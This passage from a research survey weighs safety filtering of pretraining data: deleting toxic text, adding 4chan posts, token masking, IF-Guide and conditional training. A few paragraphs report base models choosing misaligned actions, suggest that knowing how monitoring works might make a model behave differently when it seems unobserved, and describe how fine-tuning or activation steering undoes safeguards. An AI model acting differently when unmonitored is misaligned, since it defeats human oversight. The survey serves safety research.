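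Models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity, even after all the models were fine-tuned on labelled examples. The model that identified toxicity best was trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic 8 percent. Extra data can't explain that improvement, since the inverse filter also shrank the corpus.

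The filters also affected question answering, which is mostly unrelated to toxicity. Average performance fell by 2.7 percent at the 0.3 threshold and rose by 1.7 percent with the inverse filter. One likely reason is that text with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and of higher measured quality. Books scored as both the most toxic and among the best written. Some of the loss may therefore come from deleting good prose rather than abuse.

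If a model needs to recognise toxicity in order to avoid it, developers have a weaker case for saying, as they reasonably could in 2023, that a chatbot has to be polite but doesn't need to be good at spotting hate speech.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested this by following models through the steps after pretraining. The Harvard researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on C4 alone and on mixtures with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent 4chan posts. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so the added posts increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens instead of displacing clean text. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

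The researchers' main method for making the models less toxic was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that each try to tell toxic text from harmless text using the activity of a single attention head. (Attention heads carry information between tokens, and this model has 384.) Each probe finds a direction in that activity that separates the two kinds of text. The researchers then picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activity away from the toxic side.

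The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan. Perspective rated the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Steering | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
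| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but less toxic with any amount of steering. Among steered models, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

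Steering also makes a model worse at ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering. It is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but no better on RTP (14.3 compared with 13.3). The evidence for including the 4chan data is stronger with weak steering, where the 4chan model matches the RTP toxicity of the C4 model with medium steering and has a lower loss.

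The results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, are probably more relevant to developers because DPO is a common post-training method. After DPO, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RTP, while the model with 10 percent 4chan scored 27.5 and 13.0 with almost the same loss. A share of 15 percent worked about as well, and 20 percent was somewhat worse. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the 4chan data helped much less, lowering the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

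The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, 46 percent of the attacks succeeded on the C4 model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on that 7.5-point difference is about 10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why abuse might help

The proposed explanation is about how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. If "toxic" overlaps with "informal", for instance, steering a model away from toxicity also makes it stiffer. The paper defines the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

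entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction vector of length 1, so a value of 0 means that the concept does not share its direction with any other concept, and a value of 1 means that it shares its direction completely.

The first experiment used a tiny model that had to represent 12 sequences in four internal dimensions. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement to about 0.8, the same level as the others. By analogy, a model that has rarely seen abuse may store toxicity in a direction that it mostly uses for something else.

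The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct, because the researchers measured probe accuracy there, not entanglement. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than in the C4 model. The gain was concentrated in a group of unusually accurate heads, the ones steering relies on.

Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model but by only 0.28 in the C4 model. This fits poorly with the explanation that toxicity has a cleaner direction in the 4chan model, since steering along a cleaner direction should do less damage to everything else. The 4chan model may simply respond more strongly to steering, in both helpful and harmful ways.

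4chan posts differ from web pages in style as well as toxicity, since they are short, slangy and conversational. Some of the benefit could come from training on more informal conversation, and the researchers don't report a comparison with posts from a polite forum to rule this out.

This experiment's largest limitation is that it tests a different choice from the one developers face. Welbl and colleagues estimate that about 0.6 percent of C4's documents are toxic, so a developer filtering it is deciding whether to delete those documents, not whether to make 4chan a tenth of the training data.

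Researchers also don't know whether the share of toxic text matters or the amount. The best mixture had roughly two billion tokens of 4chan. If 0.6 percent of a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens were toxic, a filter that caught 80 percent of it would still leave about 29 billion toxic tokens. An imperfect filter on a modern corpus may therefore leave the model plenty of abuse to learn from if the amount matters, but if the share matters, even an unfiltered corpus has far too little to reproduce the effect.

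### Where deletion worked

*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that deletion can work. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological threats. For the main part of training, they deleted every document containing at least two terms from a specialist list, which removed 8.42 percent of documents.

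The study tested two filters on the last 50 billion training tokens. The stronger one used the list alone and removed 9.36 percent of documents. The weaker one had a classifier check the documents flagged by the list, and removed 4.96 percent. The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that the stronger filter removed a lot of harmless science. The weaker filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

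The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the knowledge test that stopped them from comparing the possible answers. Other abilities hardly suffered. *Deep Ignorance* reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the stronger filter and no notable drop with the weaker one. The researchers think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. That may be right for a specialised scientific subject, but their benchmarks would not have detected losses like those Welbl and colleagues found for particular dialects and groups.

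The knowledge missing from the filtered models was also hard to restore. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Further training on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

However, when a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood both harmful fine-tuning and a supplied passage. Filtering will therefore help less if the model can search the web and the information is easy to find. The tests used multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge, and the models had no chat training, so the results don't directly measure how much help a finished assistant would give.

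Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of related knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part above chance:

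1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The drop is only 2.9 percentage points, but the unfiltered model's score was already low. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues don't report how much text they removed. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples and a smaller corpus can't explain the result.

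They also found that a classifier can score well on tests but work poorly as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, was the most accurate of their classifiers on artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons test than a model trained without a filter. They suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

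### Knowledge and manners

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a way to reconcile these findings. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model can't easily acquire it if it isn't trained on the relevant documents. Propensities are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, and they require no special facts. A model can pick them up from ordinary text, and it may need to see examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. On this view, developers should remove text that teaches knowledge a model ought to lack, but removing text is a poor way to teach values.

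*Safety Pretraining* found that filtering alone was insufficient. *Deep Ignorance* later tested the filtered models from that paper and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

But the experiments behind the two halves of this proposal are hard to compare. One added abusive text to the training data and measured the model's politeness after steering or post-training, while the others removed scientific text and measured what the model knew. Removing text can also change how politely a model writes, at least in a base model. DeepMind's filtered models wrote much less toxic text than its unfiltered one. The claim about values therefore has to be limited to the finished model.

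*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with 1.7 billion parameters. With ordinary sampling, the least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text. The other three had also trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. The result shows that deleting harmful text is less effective alone than when combined with this added material. It doesn't show that deletion is worse than leaving the corpus unfiltered, because none of the four models was trained on an unfiltered corpus.

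*Alignment Pretraining* gives evidence for both sides, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Its filter removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, and cut the pretraining data by 9.3 percent. In scenarios with two possible actions, the filtered base model chose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered one. Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked much better than deletion. The filtered model's answers on a separate personality test were closer to random, so it may partly have been ignorant of how an AI is supposed to act.

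The same project also trained a model on extra documents about misbehaving AI. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 51 percent of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model. After identical post-training, it did so less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that, as with the 4chan models, early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. They trained each version only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

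Two other results are harder to fit into the proposal. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) deleted the 3.39 percent of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small training corpus, and social bias in the resulting model fell significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. Deletion therefore reduced bias even though bias is a tendency and not a fact. However, the model was very small and had no post-training that could have benefited from the deleted text.

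*No Safe Dose* (2026) varied the amount of unsafe material used to train image generators. Increasing the amount led to much more nudity and sexual content in the output but barely affected hate or self-harm. A generator should avoid all of these, so the distinction between knowledge and behaviour doesn't predict this difference. The paper's explanation is that nudity is visually concrete, while whether an image is hateful depends on interpretation.

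A better rule may be to ask whether a model could reconstruct the harm from the remaining text. It probably couldn't reconstruct an unusual laboratory result, but it could learn how to insult someone from almost any novel. This rule also handles text that both conveys knowledge and affects behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* gives the example of detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which is technical knowledge but might also lead a model to behave differently in situations that appear unmonitored.

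Deleting knowledge can complicate later safety training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models trained to refuse questions about a removed subject did so less reliably after document filtering than after token filtering.

### Larger models

The results for knowledge have held up in somewhat larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering was more effective in the larger ones, where the excluded capability was weaker and harder to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the work on token-level filtering found a similar trend in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

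These models are still small by commercial standards, and the trend may not continue. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released models. It also notes that language models can be surprisingly good at inferring facts from scattered, harmless text. A more capable model might therefore need a more thorough filter.

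There is less evidence about toxic behaviour in larger models. Nobody seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger model. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest, but it studied AI misbehaviour, not toxicity. In *No Safe Dose*, tripling the size of an image generator to 3.6 billion parameters made little difference. When 1.2 percent of the training data was unsafe, about 20 percent of the output was unsafe at either size.

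Scale may also change how filtering affects a model's general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough computing power, using no quality filter works best, because large models trained for long enough can benefit even from poor text. The experiments tested filtering for quality, not harm. But they make it less likely that a toxicity filter will improve a large model's general ability, as *Dolma*'s strictest setting seemed to do for small ones.

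### What would refute the distinction

Researchers could test the claim about values by training three large models: one on an ordinary web corpus, one on the same corpus without its toxic documents, and one on the corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. All three would get the same thorough post-training. People, rather than Perspective, would then rate how toxic the models' answers were, how well they recognised abuse, and how they held up against attacks and further fine-tuning. If the model trained without toxic documents did at least as well as the unfiltered one on all of these, then a model does not need to read abuse to behave well. If it did worse than both others, the claim would be much stronger.

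The claim about knowledge would fail if larger models inferred the deleted facts from the remaining text, or if a small amount of fine-tuning restored them. It would also matter much less in practice if a filtered assistant with a search tool gave as much dangerous help as an unfiltered one. Testing this would require giving a finished assistant realistic tasks, because a multiple-choice test can't measure how much help it gives.

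Until someone runs such experiments, whether to remove toxic text depends partly on how the developer will release the model. A company that runs its own chatbot controls the post-training and any steering, so it can accept a base model that is ruder but easier to correct. If it publishes that base model, anyone can use it without those corrections. In the 4chan experiment, that would mean releasing the ruder model, which scored 49.5 on ToxiGen, instead of the one that scored 41.4.

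## Withholding only the harmful words from training

Deleting a page removes its harmless text, and the 4chan experiment suggests that a model may also benefit from reading some of the abuse. In principle, a developer can avoid both losses by keeping the page and changing how the model trains on the harmful tokens. In the motorcycle thread, the model would then learn from the carburettor advice without learning to produce the personal attack.

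### Three ways to treat a flagged token

The most direct method is to remove flagged tokens from the text before training, so the model never processes them. Because deleting them leaves broken sentences, a developer can instead replace each token with a placeholder.

Loss masking keeps the harmful words in the text, so the model still uses them as context for what follows, but leaves them out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. A developer can also penalise the model for predicting a flagged token by adding a loss term that grows with the probability the model gives that token.

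Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, cover masking and penalising with one formula, which they call SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate):

loss = −(sum of log p over unflagged tokens) − (sum of f over flagged tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token. Masking sets f to 0, while penalising sets f to log(1 − p), known as the unlikelihood loss. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

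Suppose a model gives four tokens in a row the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and a classifier has flagged the middle two.

| Token | Probability | Flagged | Ordinary loss | Masked loss | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.2 | yes | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | yes | 2.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.4 | no | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Total | | | 5.52 | 1.61 | 1.94 |

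Raising the probability of token 3 from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the ordinary loss by 0.69, so ordinary training pushes the model towards that change. The same change would raise the penalised loss by 0.12 and leave the masked loss unchanged. Token 4 counts in full in every column, and the model predicts it with the flagged tokens as context. Masked and penalised training therefore encourage the model to learn what abuse means without rewarding it for writing abuse.

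Masking reduces abuse because the model learns to predict only the continuations that the classifier did not flag. Suppose the words "you are a" occur 100 times in a corpus, 10 times before an insult, and the classifier flags eight of those insults. A model that simply learned the frequencies would give an insult a probability of 10 percent after ordinary training. Masking would cut this to about 2.2 percent (two of the remaining 92 cases), and the unlikelihood loss would cut it to 2 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the two insults that the classifier missed. The choice between the two methods can matter more in real models, which carry what they learn from one context to another, but under either method the model still trains on missed insults as it does on any other text.

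### Recognising abuse without writing it

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, which was originally trained on *Dolma*, a corpus whose sentence filter had already removed most toxic text. They started from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of the original training and repeated training on the last four billion tokens, replacing random documents with Reddit documents that had failed *Dolma*'s toxicity filter. The Reddit text made up about 212 million tokens, or 5 percent of the total.

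Much of this text was not clearly toxic. *Dolma*'s classifier placed 97 million of these tokens in harmless sentences, 34 million in definitely toxic ones, and 81 million in between. The masked version of SLUNG skipped the loss on both the definite and the uncertain cases. The other version penalised only the definite cases and trained normally on the rest, because penalising uncertain sentences had slightly damaged the model. Every token took the score of its sentence, so SLUNG's labels were no finer than those *Dolma* uses for deletion, and the two methods differed only in how they treated the labelled text.

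Wang and colleagues compared these two models with the original OLMo 1B, a model trained normally on all the Reddit text, and a model trained on only the harmless Reddit sentences, with the rest removed. They measured how toxic the models' writing was by using Perspective to score their continuations of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured how well each model recognized toxicity by training a probe on its internal activity to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

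The model trained normally on all the Reddit text wrote much more toxic text than any of the others. The original model wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the model trained normally on the same documents, and they wrote less toxic text. The advantage remained after Wang and colleagues trained all the models to follow instructions.

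The harmless Reddit sentences, a kind of control that the 4chan experiment lacked, did not improve recognition. This suggests that the benefit came from the abuse itself rather than from exposure to informal conversation.

SLUNG's advantage over deletion is that the model knows more about abuse, with a small increase in toxicity. It is no better than deletion at making a model polite, since the original model had the least toxic output. A probe shows only that the information is somewhere in the model, not whether a chatbot would use it to refuse an abusive request. Wang and colleagues leave resistance to attacks for later work.

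Masking looks like the safer of the two versions. Neither made the model worse at predicting ordinary *Dolma* text, but on harmless Reddit text, perplexity was higher with the penalty (17.9) than with masking (17.1). This suggests that the penalty also discouraged harmless writing that resembles toxic text in style. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million tokens of Reddit text, models trained with masking kept getting better at recognizing toxic text as the number of tokens grew, and their toxic output rose much less than under ordinary training.

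A second experiment tested whether a model can learn about something it does not name. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and flagged the authors' names. The model used an author's name in 34.3 percent of its answers after normal fine-tuning, 4.1 percent after masking and 1.5 percent with the penalty. The share of fully correct answers fell from 28.2 percent to 20.8 percent with masking and 22.3 percent with the penalty, still far above the 3.5 percent for a model that had never seen the facts. Even with masking alone, the model avoided names that appeared in the questions, often writing "he" or "she" instead.

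### Removing medicine token by token

The most detailed comparison of token and document filtering, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, concerns knowledge. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine while still letting them learn closely related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities worth measuring.

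They first needed a label for every token.

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one subject. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones. After dropping those with poor descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual. They then added neighbouring tokens that set off at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. The repetition is meant to catch the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
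3. Running the autoencoder on a full corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two models with 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and one backwards, since the words on either side can show whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing.

On web text, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.941 for a document classifier built on the same pair of models. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the correct answers came from the autoencoder for tokens and from Claude for documents. But classifying tokens seems harder, so any advantage of token filtering has to come from filtering smaller units of text rather than from more accurate labels.

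The labels also partly show how mixed real pages are. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, while 37 percent were more than one-tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard about as much other text as medical text, and still leave medical passages in many of the remaining pages. Some of the scattered medical tokens are probably labelling errors. The corpus consists of educational web pages, and insults may be spread quite differently from medical text.

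Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text, on text without the flagged documents, and on text with the flagged tokens either masked or replaced by a placeholder. For the models with 521 million parameters, they varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

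To compare models of different sizes, they calculated how much each filter slowed learning:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns were greater in larger models.

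The gap is real, but it looks larger as a ratio of compute than as a difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If ten times the compute cut the loss by 15 percent, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 27 percent higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown about 87 percent higher. The 7,000-fold figure is probably also an extrapolation below the smallest unfiltered model, which would have used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest.

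Tests of the finished models are easier to interpret. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, with little or no loss in other subjects. Claude judged the token-filtered models' longer answers to common health questions to be a quarter as relevant and coherent as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as correct. Those figures come from the paper's main text; the caption of the matching chart instead gives threefold and up to 20-fold reductions. One masked model blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying and social media.

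### How long the gap lasts

Someone who has a model's parameters can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text this took and compared filtering with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. For the largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, undoing masking took three times as much, and undoing replacement took 13 times as much. Masking is weaker than replacement here because the flagged words stay in the model's input and the model can still learn something about them, which is also why masking helps with abuse.

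An outside group found a much smaller advantage for token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to about one billion parameters and found that undoing token replacement took 1.26 to 2.16 times as much text as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine. *DETER*'s largest models were smaller than Rathi and Radford's, and its document filter was stricter. The filter caught 99 percent of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. A very aggressive document filter may achieve much of what token filtering does if the developer has plenty of spare text.

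In their main experiment, Glarou and Jaggi followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that penalised the model for predicting the most medical of the deleted documents. At one billion parameters, undoing this took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. They also tried penalising only the medical tokens in those documents. In their smallest model, this did somewhat less damage to performance on biology but was easier to undo, with ratios of roughly 2.4 to 2.9 compared with 3.05 for whole documents. About 70 percent of the tokens in these documents were medical, so targeting individual tokens could improve little on targeting whole documents.

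All these barriers take little training to overcome. The most resistant model needed only 2.1 million tokens of medical text, about 0.01 percent of its original training, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The knowledge itself probably takes longer to restore, because picking up the style of medical articles is easier than learning medicine.

### Why toxicity is different

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that has never learned about a subject is harder to train to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The masked model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering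 refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Their explanation is that the model only has to detect words it was never trained on. Another test supports this. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but those trained on token-filtered text struggled to tell neurology articles from infectious disease articles. They could recognize medical text as unfamiliar but had learned little about its content.

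A model can't recognise abuse by the unfamiliarity of its words, because abusive text mostly uses ordinary ones. Even if its corpus contained no threats, the model will still have been trained on "kill" in recipes that use yeast and articles about weedkiller. A sentence is a threat because of how its words fit together. Rathi and Radford give this as the reason why filtering out toxic text weakens a model's recognition of toxicity, while filtering out medical text does not stop a model from recognising medical questions.

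Rathi and Radford's other results are also limited because they removed knowledge of a subject, not rudeness, prejudice or bad values. The features in their labelling method respond to subject matter, and a feature that responds to a slur may respond just as strongly when a judge quotes it. They expect similar methods to filter out text that teaches undesirable character traits, but they have not tested this. For now, the large advantage of token filtering applies to medicine, and SLUNG's more modest results are better evidence about abuse.

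### When the labels are wrong

Token filtering depends on millions of small judgements, many of which will be wrong. Even the best classifier in Rathi and Radford's study disagreed with the autoencoder's labels for 11 percent of tokens. To see what further mistakes would do, they flipped a random share r of its decisions. With an accuracy a of 0.89, the new error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

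Flipping 5 percent of the decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, although further errors reduced its effectiveness by less and less.

Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because a large enough model can lose more harmless text and still learn the remaining subjects from fewer examples. But the stricter filters made the models worse at everything, and lowering the threshold works better for filtering medical text than abusive text. The DeepMind experiment showed that a strict toxicity filter removes a disproportionate share of harmless text about certain groups, and a larger model can't learn about those groups from text that has been removed.

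The classifier didn't need precise labels. Rathi and Radford trained versions in which each token took the label of its sentence or its whole document. These versions were only slightly worse at judging tokens, and their filtering was only slightly less effective at keeping medical knowledge out of models. In another test, a large token classifier trained on a much weaker one's labels outperformed it, while a document classifier trained the same way did worse than the classifier that supplied its labels. Single tokens give a classifier many more examples than whole documents do, so scattered labeling mistakes may partly cancel out.

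Random mistakes are probably easier to tolerate than the systematic ones real classifiers make. If a classifier misses one insult in ten at random, the model trains on about a tenth of each kind. A classifier that can't detect polite prejudice leaves nearly all of it in the corpus, and the model learns it as normal text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method that works better when the classifier misses unwanted text. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, let flagged examples change only that part, and set its parameters to zero after training. Unflagged examples can change the whole model, but in practice the unwanted ones that the classifier missed mostly changed the reserved part, because the model had already begun to store the subject there.

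One test tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Deletion worked poorly once even a little Spanish had escaped the filter. At every labelling error rate above zero, the new method left the model worse at Spanish than deletion did, though also slightly worse at English. In a larger test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed general learning by about 6 percent. It resisted fine-tuning about as well as a strict document filter, so its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors.

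### Choosing tokens by their influence

A classifier flags text based on its content, but some abusive text may have little effect on a model, and some harmless-looking text may make the model more toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects tokens by their estimated effect on the finished model's output.

They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data had counted slightly more. Retraining the model without each token in turn would answer this directly, but it would take far too long. An influence function compares two directions of change in the model's parameters instead:

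influence of a token ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ t

Training on the token moves the parameters in direction t, and moving them in direction g would make toxic output more likely. If the two point the same way, the token gets a high score. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so a change counts for less if it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. Coalson and colleagues approximated H because calculating it exactly is impractical for a language model.

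The researchers' first attempt failed. They scored whole training examples for influence, deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained a small model. Deleting up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 percent but made perplexity 21 percent worse. Many of the highest-scoring documents were full of punctuation and words like "the", which help a model write any kind of text.

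Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each token's influence on harmless output, which removed most of the influence attributed to common words. They scored tokens separately, gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, and included one neighbouring token on each side of each selected token. They selected tokens until they reached 2 percent of the corpus, and penalised the model for predicting them.

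The table shows results for Pythia-1B, an open model design with one billion parameters, which the researchers trained on a billion tokens of web text. Toxic output is the share of prompts for which Detoxify scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Accuracy is the share of story passages for which the model correctly predicted the last word.

| Method | Toxic output | Perplexity on harmless text | Accuracy |
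|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO after training | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide cut toxic output far more than deleting every training example that Detoxify scored above 0.25. It also reduced subtler prejudice. A classifier trained on ToxiGen's statements found toxic output for 23 percent of prompts instead of 56 percent. But perplexity rose, which means the loss on harmless text went up by about 0.17 per token, as much as under DeepMind's strictest document filter. The increase was small for a model with 160 million parameters and even larger than 0.17 for a second billion-parameter model. Coalson and colleagues blame the small training corpus, which is plausible but untested.

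Detoxify also selected the toxic examples that defined g, so the main test favours IF-Guide to some extent. The ToxiGen classifier is a better check, though neither classifier replaces human raters.

Some of the improvement came from selecting better tokens and some from the penalty. In a model with 410 million parameters, masking the selected tokens left toxic output at 26 percent, compared with 33 percent for the Detoxify filter. Penalising the same tokens reduced toxic output to 9 percent.

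IF-Guide's penalty is harsher than SLUNG's. For each flagged token, IF-Guide adds log p to the loss, while SLUNG adds −log(1 − p). For the four tokens in the earlier example, IF-Guide's terms total −2.30, and the total keeps falling as the flagged tokens become less likely. In the "you are a" example, the eight flagged insults would outweigh the two missed ones and push the probability of an insult towards zero. But training is also fragile, because the model can always lower its loss by making flagged tokens even less likely, even if its other predictions get worse. When Coalson and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty above 1, their models began repeating the same tokens endlessly.

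The method is also sensitive to the number of neighbouring tokens included on each side. Toxic output was 43 percent with none, 9 percent with one, and 45 percent with two. A developer would probably have to tune this number again for each new corpus.

A test by Coalson and colleagues suggests that their model kept some internal representation of toxicity, although they say their models lack the direction for it found in ordinary models. They identified a direction in the trained model's activity that suppressed toxic output, and when they reversed it, nearly everything the model wrote was toxic. The representation may help the model recognise abuse, but anyone with access to its internal activity could also use it to make the model produce abuse.

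IF-Guide may work best late in training. When Coalson and colleagues applied it to models that had already finished pretraining, toxic output fell by a factor of about four to eight, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5 percent. Filtering out medical knowledge, by contrast, worked better when it started early. Rathi and Radford found that starting 40 percent of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. A model still has the facts it learned before filtering began, but its writing style seems fairly easy to change later.

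*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores tokens without influence functions. It trains one reference model to be harmful and another to be useful, then scores each token in a fine-tuning dataset by how well the two models predict it. The method is for fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

The amount of computation IF-Guide needs is still a serious obstacle to using it in pretraining. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Coalson and colleagues cut this to 7.5 hours, with little loss of effectiveness, by computing more efficiently and using a 160-million-parameter model to choose tokens for larger ones. In the conference version, they also tested a 12-billion-parameter model, but they still consider the method impractical for the largest commercial models, which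 train on trillions of tokens.

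## Labelling, rewriting or adding text instead of deleting it

Loss masking keeps harmful words in the model's context without training the model to produce them. A developer can also label harmful text as harmful and train on it, rewrite it, or add new text to counteract it. Labelling and rewriting need a classifier to find the harmful text, so they have the same misses and false alarms as deletion, but these mistakes affect the model differently.

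### Labelling sentences as good or bad

A control token is a special marker in the training text that tells the model what kind of text follows. Researchers were already using such markers to steer a model's output in the late 2010s. In 2023, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* applied them to harmful text in pretraining, in a method called conditional training:

1. Split each document into sentences and score each sentence with a classifier.
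2. Put a "good" token before every sentence that passes the threshold and a "bad" token before every other sentence.
3. Train the model on all of it with the ordinary loss.
4. When using the model, start its output with the "good" token.

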